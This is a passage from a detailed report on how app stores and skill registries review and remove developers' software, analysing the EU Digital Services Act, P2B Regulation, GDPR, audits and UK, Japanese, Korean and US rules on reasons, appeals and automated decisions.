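Publicity came before the reversals for Material Theme, uBlock Origin Lite and Nextcloud. The timing especially suggests that publicity helped Nextcloud, whose months of private appeals had achieved nothing. But Caddora's suspended app shows that publicity isn't always necessary, and Seraleev's account stayed closed even after his complaint reached Hacker News, a widely read technology forum. Publicity can also hurt a developer. Apple and Google removed the rewards app Freecash after media coverage, and neither explained why, according to PPC Land. Google had restored the app by 6 May 2026, while its maker was still negotiating with Apple.

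### What case reports cannot show

Developers rarely publicise a rejection they deserved, and they have little reason to write about a mistake that the platform corrected quickly. Published disputes therefore overrepresent platform errors and slow appeals, and they can't be used to estimate how common either is.

The same selection may make publicity look more effective than it is. Suppose a store wrongly removes 1,000 apps and restores 600 of them within two weeks, regardless of publicity. If ten of the developers complain publicly on the first day, about six of them will get their apps back within two weeks. A reader who knew only of those ten would probably credit the complaints for the restorations.

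Well-known products are also overrepresented. Journalists cover Telegram because of its size, and thousands of users noticed when Material Theme disappeared from their editors. A developer with 50 users may have a stronger case that attracts no attention. Caddora's log partly corrects for this, but it covers only one person's apps and doesn't name them or record how many submissions the stores approved, so readers can't calculate a rejection rate from it.

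Many of these accounts give only one side. Seraleev may be right that someone else bought the fake reviews, but a developer who had bought them would have reason to tell the same story, and Tsai quotes no reply from Apple. A platform may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing another developer or helping fraudsters, or it may have no good answer, and outsiders can't tell which.

Case reports are particularly weak evidence about automation, because developers often infer it from how a message is worded. Wiseday's developer suspected that Apple's reply about screenshots came from a menu of stock replies. He argued to Apple that a picture of paper does show the app in use, because the app's main product is a printed page, and he added a more conventional screenshot in case that argument failed. If Apple had answered with the same paragraph, that would have shown that nobody addressed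 his point, but not that the reply was automated.

Observers can attribute the same kind of reply to either automation or people. Android Police treated the Raya Games case as a failure of Google's automated enforcement, while Nextcloud blamed the copy-and-paste answers it received on "underpaid and overworked people". gHacks wrote in its article on uBlock Origin Lite that machines make most review mistakes, although a human reviewer seems to have made the mistake it was reporting.

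## What does the Digital Services Act give a rejected developer?

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives developers clear rights when a platform removes a published product. The platform has to explain the removal. Unless it is a small business, it also has to let the developer complain for free and can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. Developers whose products were rejected before publication have a weaker claim to these rights. Apple maintains that its review of new apps comes before content moderation begins, and the Act's wording doesn't settle whether that is right. This matters because Apple rejects far more apps than it removes after publication.

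The Act has applied in full since February 2024. It mostly leaves stores free to write their own rules, but regulates how they explain and enforce them.

### Developers as recipients of the service

The Act's protections apply to a "recipient of the service". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, which reproduces the official text, defines a recipient as "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service", in particular to seek information or make it accessible. A developer who uploads an app for the public to find fits this description, whether the developer is an individual or a company. The Act defines consumers separately and more narrowly.

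Under the Digital Services Act, an app store is a hosting service because it stores information at a developer's request, and an online platform because it also distributes that information to the public. The information includes the app's code, description and screenshots.

The Act covers services offered to recipients located or established in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A developer in Brazil may therefore struggle to rely on it, even if users in Germany lose the app. Apple's counts don't show whether such developers are protected, because they cover the EU's storefronts rather than developers based in the EU.

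### Terms, reasons and complaints

Article 14 requires a platform to set out in its terms any restrictions it places on what people upload. The terms must describe in clear language the tools and procedures it uses for content moderation, "including algorithmic decision-making and human review". A registry that uses a language model to judge skills must therefore say so in its terms. It isn't clear that the registry must also publish the model's instructions, since the duty is to give information on policies and tools. Google could argue the same about its reviewers' enforcement guidelines.

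The platform must also apply its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to the rights of everyone involved. The requirement to be proportionate helps a developer who broke a rule but received too harsh a penalty, such as the suspension of a whole app over one old screenshot.

Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a platform restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The duty covers removals, demotions, limits on payments and account terminations. The statement must include:

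- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on someone's report or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means to make the decision or to detect the content
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the product breaks it
- how the developer can seek redress

The statement must be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and in particular must reasonably allow the developer to use the available redress. This is probably the most useful requirement in the Act for a developer contesting a decision. A notice that names a privacy policy and a version number, but not the data or server at issue, probably doesn't meet this requirement unless more detail would help attackers.

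Article 17 lets the platform send the statement on the day it acts, so the developer has no right to a hearing beforehand. Even if Apple did remove Telegram before contacting its founder, that wouldn't in itself breach the article. The platform also doesn't have to send a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (spam), so a developer mistaken for a spammer may hear nothing. The Act also allows software to make the first decision alone. The platform must disclose that it used automated means, but the article doesn't expressly require it to name the model or report the model's confidence.

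Under Article 20, a rejected developer has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the product breaks no rule, or that the developer's conduct doesn't justify the measure. It must also give reasons for its answer and tell the developer about other ways to seek redress, including the independent dispute bodies under Article 21.

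Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A rescan like ClawHub's would not be enough on its own, but a language model could probably draft the answer for a person to approve. The Act doesn't specify how much that person has to check, or require that they had no part in the first decision.

### What small platforms escape

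The Act exempts small businesses from some of these duties. A small business has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, and companies in the same group generally count together.

| Duty | Article | Does a small platform owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms, applied diligently | 14 | Yes |
| Statement of reasons | 17 | Yes |
| Internal complaint system | 20 | No |
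| Entries in the EU's public database | 24(5) | No |
| Public reports, including error rates | 15 | No |

A platform that outgrows the limits gets another 12 months before it must run a complaint system. The exemptions don't apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

The limits are based on a platform's staff and money, regardless of how many products it judges. A skill registry the size of ClawHub could manage with very few employees if a language model did the reviewing, so it could make tens of thousands of automated judgments without having to offer developers an appeal. It would still have to explain each removal.

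Some registries may fall outside the Act. It covers only services "normally provided for remuneration", a phrase from an older EU directive. The money doesn't have to come from users, so the Act probably covers a free registry that supports a company's paid products, but it might not cover one that volunteers run with no commercial purpose. ClawHub's position depends on facts about OpenClaw's staff, funding and EU users that its guidance for publishers doesn't include.

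### Does the Act cover refusal before publication?

In its report for the first half of 2025, Apple writes that all apps and updates go through its review "before becoming subject to any content moderation decisions". It lists only live apps among the app content it moderates. If Apple is right that this review isn't content moderation, it doesn't have to count rejections in its reports under the Act, and it has an argument for not sending statements of reasons about them.

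Article 3(t) of the Digital Services Act defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", that aim in particular at detecting, identifying and addressing illegal content or information that breaks the provider's terms, where recipients of the service provided it. The definition includes measures that affect the information's availability, visibility or accessibility, such as demotion, disabling access or removal, and measures that affect a recipient's ability to provide the information.

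Apple's review of new apps seems to fit the definition. Apple uses software and human reviewers to check apps for breaches of the App Review Guidelines, which, in its report, it counts among its terms and conditions. The developer provides the app by uploading it, and a rejection keeps it unavailable. The definition doesn't require the app to have been public first.

Apple could argue that the Act's examples of measures against content all concern things already in circulation, since a store can't demote or remove an app it has never listed. It could also compare deciding what to list to a shop choosing its stock. Both arguments have some force, but "such as" introduces examples rather than a complete list, and a shop doesn't usually hold a supplier's goods at the supplier's request while it decides.

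Apple's treatment of user reviews weakens its position further. Its automated tools block some reviews before they appear, for instance for spam or profanity. Apple describes this as moderation "both before and after publication" and includes the blocked reviews in its totals. It introduces that count with "Nonetheless", which suggests it doesn't think it has to include them. But Article 3(t) gives no reason to treat blocked reviews and blocked apps differently.

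Even if refusing an app is content moderation, the developer doesn't automatically get a statement of reasons. Articles 17 and 20 each list the decisions they cover, and neither list uses the term "content moderation". The closest entry in Article 17 is "any restrictions of the visibility of specific items of information", which includes removing content or disabling access to it. A developer would argue that the store holds a finished app and that only the refusal keeps the public from seeing it. Apple would argue that a refusal doesn't restrict the app's visibility, because the app was never visible.

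The possible readings have quite different results:

| Reading | What a developer gets after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Refusal is not content moderation and does not restrict visibility | Published rules and diligent enforcement under Article 14 |
| Refusal is content moderation but does not restrict visibility | The same, plus terms that describe the review tools and public reports that count refusals |
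| Refusal is content moderation and restricts visibility | All of this, plus a statement of reasons and, except on small platforms, a complaint system |

Article 14 probably applies on any of these readings, because it covers "any restrictions" on the use of the service that concern what recipients provide, and a rule about which apps may enter the store is such a restriction. A refused developer can therefore insist on diligent and proportionate treatment even if Apple is right about content moderation.

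Ernst & Young's 2025 audit for Apple gives refused developers some support, because the auditors tested the complaint system under Article 20 by examining appeals "regarding rejections or developer terminations". On Apple's apparent reading, Article 20 might not cover rejection appeals. The auditors also checked that Apple had told the developers in their sample of appeals about out-of-court dispute settlement. To test diligent enforcement under Article 14, they sampled app reviews that had ended in approval, rejection or escalation, and checked that Apple had told developers the result.

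This isn't a legal ruling, and Ernst & Young expressly gave no opinion on Apple's legal determinations. Some of the rejections may have concerned apps that were already live. Apple may also offer everyone the same appeal because one system is simpler to run. Its guide to redress under the Act has a heading for account terminations and app removals, but none for refusals.

Apple's figures show how much the narrow reading leaves out. Of the 17.7 million measures Apple reported for the first half of 2025, only 1,256 were based on an App Review Guideline other than the one behind its cleanup of outdated apps. The "App Completeness" guideline is behind over 40% of unresolved issues in review, but it accounts for 20 of the reported measures. "Minimum Functionality" accounts for six, and the rule on accurate screenshots for one. Developers encounter these rules mainly during app review, which Apple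 doesn't include in its count.

The narrow reading would also favor platforms that review software before publishing it. Mozilla has usually published extensions after automated validation and sometimes rejected them later, so a developer who fails the later review gets a statement of reasons. If Apple finds the same fault before publication, it might have no obligation under Article 17. Both developers are affected similarly, although the Mozilla developer also loses existing users.

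The best argument for the narrow reading may be that a formal statement and a public database entry for each refusal would add millions of routine records. Many refusals concern a broken login or a missing file, which the developer fixes within days. But stores already send a message about each refusal, so adding the facts, whether software was used and how to seek redress shouldn't take much work. Legislators could also change the law to require reasons without a database entry.

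On the wording alone, Apple's review fits the definition of content moderation better than Apple's description. The right to a statement of reasons is less certain, because "restrictions of the visibility" describes a refusal less naturally. Only a court can settle the point, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

### Error rates for automated tools

Article 15 requires all but small platforms to publish reports on their content moderation. A platform that uses automated means must describe them, state their precise purposes, and give indicators of their accuracy and "possible rate of error". Very large platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

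Apple gives no accuracy figures because, it says, people make the decisions. It made this argument in August 2024 and again in its 2025 report, when discussing user reviews. According to PPC Land, Apple gave the same reason in each of the fields for accuracy, precision and recall in its report for early 2026.

These measures make sense even when a person has the last word. Suppose software flags 1,000 apps and reviewers confirm violations in 600 of them. A separate check of unflagged apps then leads to an estimate that the software missed another 200. If the people are right,

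*precision = 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%*

*recall = 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 75%*

Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the software found. Apple could calculate precision from records it presumably already keeps. Recall would take more work, because somebody would have to examine apps that the software passed.

The Act's definition of content moderation includes "detecting" and "identifying", so a tool that only flags apps is still an automated means of moderation. The tool's own accuracy is meaningful even though, as Apple points out, a false flag does a developer little harm if a reviewer dismisses it. That is a reason to publish the final error rate as well.

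Apple acknowledged in its 2025 report that software alone removes some ratings and reviews, which also conflicts with the claim that people decide. Apple's reason for leaving out error rates doesn't hold for those removals. According to PPC Land, Apple maintained in 2026 that software alone carried out no removals or account restrictions. Apple has either changed its practice or begun to describe the same practice differently.

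Automated detection preceded 62.6% of the measures Apple took against breaches of its terms in early 2026 (7.36 million of 11.76 million). The figure for early 2025 was about 40%, but the two aren't safely comparable because platforms have since moved to a common reporting template. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that earlier reports used incompatible labels and categories. Every platform now has a field for its error rate, so a missing rate is easier to notice.

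Apple's auditor, Ernst & Young, didn't object to the omission and gave Apple a positive conclusion on Article 15 for the reports of August 2024 and February 2025. Its summary of the article's requirements mentions information on "the use of automated means" but not accuracy or error. It then checked Apple's reports for information about automation and found it.

Google measures its moderation systems' performance. Its auditors inspected dashboards and reports for one sampled system and found no significant change in performance against preset thresholds. This monitoring would detect a model that had suddenly become worse, but it could miss one that had always rejected too many legitimate apps.

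### What the audits and the public database can show

Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Ernst & Young's 2025 audits of both stores were favourable on the articles that matter most to developers. The App Store passed every requirement the auditors tested under Articles 17 and 20, and 87 of the 90 tested overall. Two of its three failures concerned people who had reported illegal content. From September to December 2024, Apple did not acknowledge their reports or tell them its decisions.

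Google Play received passing assessments for sending statements of reasons, for what those statements contain, and for providing access to a complaints process and handling complaints. Its failures included two that directly affected developers. Until mid-April 2025, Google's distribution agreement with developers had no summary and was available only in English, although the Act requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of all the EU countries they serve.

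A pass means less than it seems to, because the companies supply working definitions of the Act's vague terms.

| Requirement | Apple's benchmark | Google's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Handle complaints in a timely way | Within 4 days | At least 80% within 10 business days, barring special circumstances |
| Report the outcome without undue delay | Within 4 days of closing the case | Within 5 business days of processing the appeal, barring special circumstances |
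| Enforce rules diligently, objectively and proportionately | A business conduct policy, with annual training for staff | Decisions based on objective, non-arbitrary policies |
| Give precise and specific reasons | "Free from superfluous detail" | None listed |

Apple's test for precise reasons, that they contain no superfluous detail, is particularly odd because "Your app breaks guideline 2.1" would pass it while giving the developer almost no information. Apple also interprets the duty to let developers use their redress as a duty to provide enough information about the redress options. A notice could then pass by explaining where to complain, even if the developer couldn't tell what to complain about.

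Google's audit has no separate conclusion on Article 17(4), which requires reasons good enough to support a challenge. The auditors checked that statements of reasons were clear and specific, but their listed criteria didn't include whether a developer could use them to contest the decision.

The auditors would normally record a failure only if more than 5% of cases fell short or a control failed for more than 5% of the year. If that threshold applied to the 48,205 apps that Apple removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, Apple could issue about 2,400 defective statements without changing the audit result.

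The audit that passed Google Play's handling of complaints is partly out of date. The auditors found no time limit on appeals shorter than six months, but Google introduced its 180-day limit on termination appeals after the period they examined.

Article 24(5) requires all but small platforms to submit their statements of reasons for restrictions to a public EU database, without undue delay and without personal data. The database offers a different kind of evidence, but it can't show whether a stated fault was real.

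Large counts can also be misleading. If Apple files one entry for each app it removes, more than three quarters of its app entries for early 2025 would come from the cleanup of outdated apps (37,406 of 48,205). The average specificity of the entries would then mostly reflect one standard explanation, and disputed cases, such as a privacy violation that the developer denies, would hardly affect it.

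The automation fields need similar care. Apple says that people decide what happens to published apps, so it presumably would not mark those decisions as fully automated. Another store with the same software and an equally quick human check might describe its decisions as partly automated. The two stores' entries would then differ even though they had treated developers in much the same way.

### A skill removed after a language model's verdict

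Suppose a developer in Portugal publishes a skill that copies log files to a backup server the user chooses. The registry is a commercial service with 80 employees and €15 million in both turnover and assets, so it is too big for the small-business exemption. A month later, the registry rechecks its catalogue with a new language model. The model classifies the skill as stealing data, and the registry removes it automatically.

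The removal is a restriction under Article 17, because the skill was public and the registry believes it breaks the rules. "Malicious: violates our security policy" wouldn't be enough as a statement of reasons. The registry would need to say that it removed version 1.4 in all countries until further notice, after a check on its own initiative. It would also need to quote the instruction to copy the log folder, explain why it considers this data theft, disclose that it used a language model both to detect the problem and to make the decision, and link to the complaint form.

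The developer can now see that the model quoted the instruction to copy the files but missed an earlier line that has the user choose the server. The developer has six months to file a complaint citing that line. The registry can have the model read the skill again, but a qualified person has to supervise the decision on the complaint. If the earlier line resolves the objection, the registry must restore the skill without undue delay.

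If the registry's terms mention only "security checks", the developer could also argue that they breach Article 14 by not disclosing algorithmic decision-making. Such a breach wouldn't prove that the verdict was wrong, so establishing it may not get the skill reinstated.

If the registry had left the skill online with a warning label, the answer would depend on what the label meant. The Commission's form for the public database lists labels among the restrictions a platform can report, which suggests that a label can count as a restriction of visibility. But Article 17 applies only if the platform thinks the content is illegal or breaks its terms. It would probably apply if the registry labeled the skill as a tool for theft, but might not if the registry only noted that the skill can read users' files, even if that drove most of them away.

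If the registry had 20 employees and €2 million in turnover, it would still owe the developer the statement of reasons, but it could ignore the complaint without breaching Article 20. The developer might have rights under other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection or on platforms and their business users.

If the same model had rejected the skill on the day of upload, the registry could have quoted the same sentence and the developer could have given the same answer. But the registry could argue that it owed neither a statement of reasons nor a hearing, because a skill nobody had seen had no visibility to restrict.

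## What do other laws and regulators require?

The small registry in the Portuguese example could ignore a complaint without breaching the Digital Services Act. The P2B Regulation, an older EU law on how platforms treat businesses, wouldn't change that, because it exempts the same small companies from running a complaint system. But it does require them to give reasons, and unlike the Digital Services Act, it entitles some developers to 30 days' notice before a platform closes their account.

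### The P2B Regulation

The Regulation has applied since July 2020 and covers app stores. It protects only developers who are established in the EU and use the store to offer goods or services to consumers there as part of a trade or profession. It probably doesn't protect someone who publishes free skills as a hobby, and it may not protect a company that sells extensions only to other businesses.

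Under Article 4, a store that restricts or suspends an individual product must send the developer a statement of reasons before or when the restriction takes effect. The statement must refer to the specific facts behind the decision and the ground in the store's terms. If somebody reported the product, it must also refer to the contents of that report. If a store takes down an extension after outside researchers complain, the developer should therefore learn what the researchers alleged.

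The store must send a developer its reasons at least 30 days before ending the whole service. This protects the account more than the income from it, because the store can suspend each app immediately, with reasons, and close the account a month later. That may be why the small studio whose apps Apple removed in October 2025 received a notice that described its termination as still pending.

The 30 days don't apply if the law requires the store to act sooner, if national law gives it an imperative reason to terminate, or if it can show that the developer has repeatedly broken its terms. For repeated breaches, the store doesn't have to give reasons either. This is a large gap, because a store can usually point to earlier violations when it closes an account, and some of those may be mistaken rejections that the developer accepted.

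But the store must show that "the business user concerned" committed the breaches. If the violations that Google held against Raya Games were a former employee's, they would fit this exception poorly.

Article 11 of the P2B Regulation requires a free internal complaint system that handles complaints within a reasonable time and gives each developer an individual answer. It doesn't expressly stop software from deciding the complaint. It covers complaints about any measure that relates directly to the service and affects the developer, which is broader than the list in the Digital Services Act. A developer whose app never reached the store may therefore have a better claim to a complaint procedure than to a statement of reasons under Article 4, which raises the same question of whether refusing a new app "restricts" anything.

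### The proposal to repeal it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes its rules as partly redundant since the Digital Services Act. Under the Commission's text, Articles 4 and 11 would have stayed in force until the end of 2032.

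Several member states objected to a full repeal. In April 2026 the country then chairing the Council, where the governments negotiate, suggested amending the Regulation instead. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) lists the provisions on contract terms, ranking, differentiated treatment and enforcement as staying indefinitely. Other articles would end on two different dates. The articles on restrictions and complaints are not on the permanent list, so rejected developers would still lose the rights that matter most to them, but later than under a full repeal.

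The chair kept the compromise in June and added a review of the surviving articles every three years, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), dated 21 June, is headed as a mandate for negotiations with Parliament. Its title still lists the P2B Regulation among the laws to be repealed, but it repeats the Commission's title and does not reliably show what the document contains. EACCNY (2026), a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reported that the Council hoped to adopt the package by the end of the year. The P2B Regulation stays in force until a final text agreed by Parliament and the Council takes effect.

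The Digital Services Act would fill only part of the gap:

| Situation | P2B Regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| The store plans to close the account | 30 days' notice, with exceptions | No advance notice |
| The store drops a product for a reason other than illegality or a breach of its terms | Reasons required | No statement of reasons required |
| Somebody reported the product | The reasons must refer to what the report contained | The reasons must disclose, where relevant, that the store acted on a report |
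| The developer has repeatedly broken the rules | Possibly no reasons on termination | Reasons still required |
| Software alone decides the complaint | Not expressly forbidden | Forbidden |

The 30 days' notice would be the most serious loss. Developers can use that time to gather evidence, warn customers or move to another store, all of which are harder once the account is gone.

Researchers would also lose the yearly figures on complaints and their outcomes that Article 11 obliges platforms to publish. Apple's reports under that article are the ones that record why it reversed each decision. However, Apple received only 211 P2B complaints in five years, so few developers seem to use the procedure.

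### When the decision is about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so a solo developer can rely on it but Raya Games couldn't. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing an account from which someone earns a living probably meets that test, but delaying a minor update probably doesn't.

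Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A store would most likely rely on its contract with the developer. Even then, the developer can demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. Article 22 has no exemption for small companies, so a solo publisher might get human review from a 20-person registry even though the Digital Services Act doesn't require the registry to provide it.

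Stores that have a person confirm an automated recommendation would argue that the decision isn't solely automated. The EU Court of Justice made that argument harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score predicting whether a woman would repay a loan, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score.

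A developer is in much the same position when a registry follows an outside scanner's verdict. The ruling may also help developers when one company runs both the software and the human check, if the reviewers nearly always agree with the software. But the case involved two separate companies, and the Court didn't decide that question.

The harder problem for developers is that the GDPR applies only to personal data. Unlike SCHUFA's score, which described a person, a malware score describes a file. In 2017, the Court held in *Nowak* (C-434/16) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A developer could argue that a reviewer's assessment of code published under the developer's own name is also personal data, though this would extend the ruling well beyond exams.

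Account sanctions fit Article 22 better. When a platform combines a developer's past violations, payment details and links to banned accounts, it is assessing the developer. ClawHub's daily checks of publishers for signs of abuse also seem to fit, since they can lead to action against an account without a human decision.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerns what the company must explain. A mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible.

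For a closed developer account, such an explanation could be: "We linked you to a banned developer because you both used the same bank card. Without that link, your account would have stayed open." The developer could then show that the card belonged to a former employer. A list of every signal in the fraud model would be longer and probably less useful.

The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which the company behind the Houston teachers' ratings cited to withhold its method. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets.

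The Digital Omnibus would also amend Article 22. The Council of the EU's April note keeps the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions, but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier for stores to use. Developers would keep the right to human intervention, which is what most of them would want from Article 22.

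### Two EU laws with less to offer

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask the organisation using an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, which the Act lists by area of use. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment among the areas. App review isn't one of them, so the right doesn't extend to developers whose software a language model judges.

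The nearest entry is employment, which includes "access to self-employment" and the ending of work-related contracts. A developer who lives on app sales could try to use it, but the argument is weak. The entry covers selecting, managing and evaluating people for work, and an app store sells a developer's product without employing the developer. A language model that decides whether a person's software reaches the public can therefore fall outside the high-risk category, however much depends on the decision.

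The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", covers app stores directly. Article 6(12) requires Apple and Google to apply "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory general conditions of access" to their stores. They must publish those conditions and include a way to settle disputes outside the company. The Commission assesses whether the conditions comply.

Article 6(12) covers a store's "general" conditions of access, so a developer could use it to argue that the appeal procedure is unfair to everyone, or that a rule favours the store's own apps. It is much less useful to a developer who accepts the rule but complains that a reviewer misread the app. According to the Act's recitals, the provision also doesn't create a right of access to the store. ClawHub and the other skill registries aren't gatekeepers, so Article 6(12) doesn't apply to them.

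### What Apple and Google promised the UK

Under UK law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for firms with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA gave Apple and Google that status for their mobile platforms in October 2025, for five years. It could then have imposed binding "conduct requirements" on app review, but instead accepted voluntary commitments, which took effect on 1 April 2026. The UK also kept its own version of the P2B Regulation after leaving the EU, so an EU repeal wouldn't affect British developers' rights in the UK.

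Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) and the corresponding document from Google differ in several ways that matter to a rejected developer:

| Subject | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a rejection | How the submission breaks the guidelines | "An explanation" |
| Appeal | A right to go to the App Review Board, including to challenge a guideline | A reviewer who took no part in the first decision |
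| Retaliation | None for complaints, public comment or the use of legal rights, subject to reservations | No adverse treatment "solely" because of a complaint, an appeal or contact with the CMA about the commitments |
| Time for review | Aims to decide 90% of submissions within 24 hours | No target |
| Time for appeals | Will publish the share completed within 60 days | Will publish the median time to act on a complaint |

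Neither company promises to identify the evidence behind a rejection or to say whether software made the decision. Apple could keep its promise to give reasons by sending a general paragraph about screenshots, like the one it sent to Wiseday's developer. Apple's most useful promise may be a less prominent one, to review an app under the guidelines in force when the developer submitted it. Some reviews now take weeks, so a rule might otherwise change while the app is waiting.

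The promises on retaliation have gaps too. Apple reserves the right to enforce its rules and to respond to developers who have "not acted in good faith", and it would judge good faith itself. Google's use of the word "solely" leaves room for decisions with mixed motives. The law firm Ashfords (2026) says the commitments protect developers who publicly criticise the stores, but only Apple's text mentions public comment.

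The published figures could be more valuable. By 31 March 2027, Apple must report how many submissions by UK developers it rejected in 2026, how many rejections developers appealed and how many it overturned. Apple's worldwide report lacks those appeal figures. Together they would allow outsiders to calculate a minimum error rate. If Apple rejected 10,000 submissions and overturned 100 of them on appeal because they had broken no rule, then at least

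*100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%*

of the rejections were mistaken. The true rate could be much higher, since some developers with good cases don't appeal and some lose. The minimum also depends on Apple leaving out cases in which the developer fixed the app before the Board approved it. Apple's existing figures for removals give a minimum of about 0.25% for 2025 (423 restored out of 166,899), but only if all 423 restorations corrected Apple's own mistakes.

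### The critics and the CMA's answer

The CMA received 53 responses to the draft commitments, and most opposed them. The Coalition for App Fairness (2026), a non-profit representing over 80 companies, wanted binding rules instead. It also asked for deadlines for appeals, a target time for Google's reviews, a time limit for the tenth of Apple's reviews that take longer than a day, and an explicit ban on retaliation. As evidence that a ban was needed, it cited Apple's termination of Epic Games Sweden's developer account in 2024, which Apple had blamed partly on Epic's public criticism of Apple's plans for complying with EU law.

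The Coalition's objection to voluntary commitments is strong, even though it represents companies that would gain from rival stores and cheaper payments, and much of its response covers those subjects. If Apple breaks a commitment, the CMA can't fine it, and developers can't sue for damages as they could if Apple breached a conduct requirement. The CMA would first have to create a binding rule. The Coalition estimates about two months for drafting, at least one for consultation, two or more for revision and perhaps six before the rule applies. The CMA could therefore investigate a breach only after about 11 months.

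In its reply, the CMA (2026) conceded that the "main drawback" of commitments was the lack of direct enforcement. It argued that they would bring improvements sooner and free its staff for other work. It also argued that both companies had good reason to comply because it would monitor them and could still impose binding rules, which it expects to do quickly if the rules are based on the commitments. The main disagreement is whether the threat of a rule next year is enough to influence companies that, as the Coalition points out, have resisted court orders and regulators elsewhere.

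The CMA did obtain some changes. After the consultation, both companies added their promises on retaliation. The CMA also persuaded Apple to report how many reviews it completes within four days, and Google to publish its average and median review times and the time within which it completes 99% of reviews. These figures should show whether the long waits that game studios described this autumn are rare.

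The CMA refused to set deadlines for appeals because appeals can depend on detailed facts and need more information from the developer. That is a fair objection to a rigid limit, but the CMA accepted a weak substitute from Apple, the percentage of appeals completed within 60 days. Apple could report 100% even if every developer had waited eight weeks. Apple's P2B complaints in the EU took about four days on average, so a much stricter measure seems possible.

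The two sides also disagreed about notice of new rules. Apple plans to announce material changes to its guidelines on the day they take effect, with extra time to comply where it thinks appropriate. The Coalition for App Fairness regards this as a breach of the P2B Regulation, which requires at least 15 days' notice of changes to a platform's terms. It proposed one month's notice for simple changes and three months' for major ones. The CMA answered that security problems can require immediate changes and that the companies already allow time to adapt. For example, Apple announced new age ratings in July 2025 and gave developers until the end of January 2026 to comply.

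The security argument isn't very persuasive, because the P2B Regulation already lets a platform skip the notice period to deal with an unforeseen and imminent danger such as malware or fraud. Apple added a footnote acknowledging its P2B obligations, but kept the announcement on the same day.

Each company's first half-yearly report was due by 30 September 2026. Apple submits its report to the CMA in confidence. Google's was to include public figures on submissions, rejections and suspensions from April to June, but not on appeals. The CMA promised its own assessment before the end of 2026. As of 5 December, *Apple’s mobile platform*, the CMA's public record of the case, didn't list one. The CMA's overview of its work on mobile platforms, which covers events up to October 2026, doesn't mention results from either report.

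Since accepting the commitments, the CMA has proposed binding requirements on links to outside payment options and access to the iPhone's contactless chip. So it is prepared to use its stronger powers, but hasn't yet proposed using them for app review.

### Japan, South Korea and the United States

Japan's act on competition in smartphone software, fully in force since December 2025, forbids Apple and Google from treating developers unfairly in the conditions for using their app stores. An earlier Japanese law on the transparency of digital platforms is closer to the P2B Regulation. Japan designated both companies' stores under that law in 2021. A designated platform must disclose its reasons when it refuses some of a business's products, and must give reasons before it stops dealing with the business altogether. It must also maintain a complaint procedure and report on it to the government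 every year.

South Korea regulates outcomes more than procedure. Since 2021 its Telecommunications Business Act has prohibited app stores from unjustly delaying the review of an app or unjustly deleting one. In October 2023 the country's communications regulator concluded that Apple and Google had unfairly delayed reviews and forced developers to use particular payment methods. It proposed fines totalling 68 billion won, about $50 million at the time. A developer can therefore ask a regulator to act on a slow review, which neither the Digital Services Act nor the UK commitments clearly allow. But the prohibition on unjust deletion doesn't in itself require a store to tell a developer why it deleted an app.

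The United States has no general federal law that entitles a developer to reasons for a rejection or to an appeal. Developers depend mainly on their contracts with the stores. Those who sue face laws that protect platforms' decisions about content, and all six suits against platforms in Stewart's study failed because of these laws.

American competition law has done more to open other stores to developers than to help them contest a rejection. Since 22 July 2026, Google has supplied Google Play listings to rival Android stores in the US unless the developer opts out (Google, 2026). This is little help to a developer whose app Google has refused, because the app has no listing to share. The developer can submit the app directly to a rival store, but that store will have its own review, and no federal law requires either store to explain a rejection.

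## Who outside the platform can review a decision?

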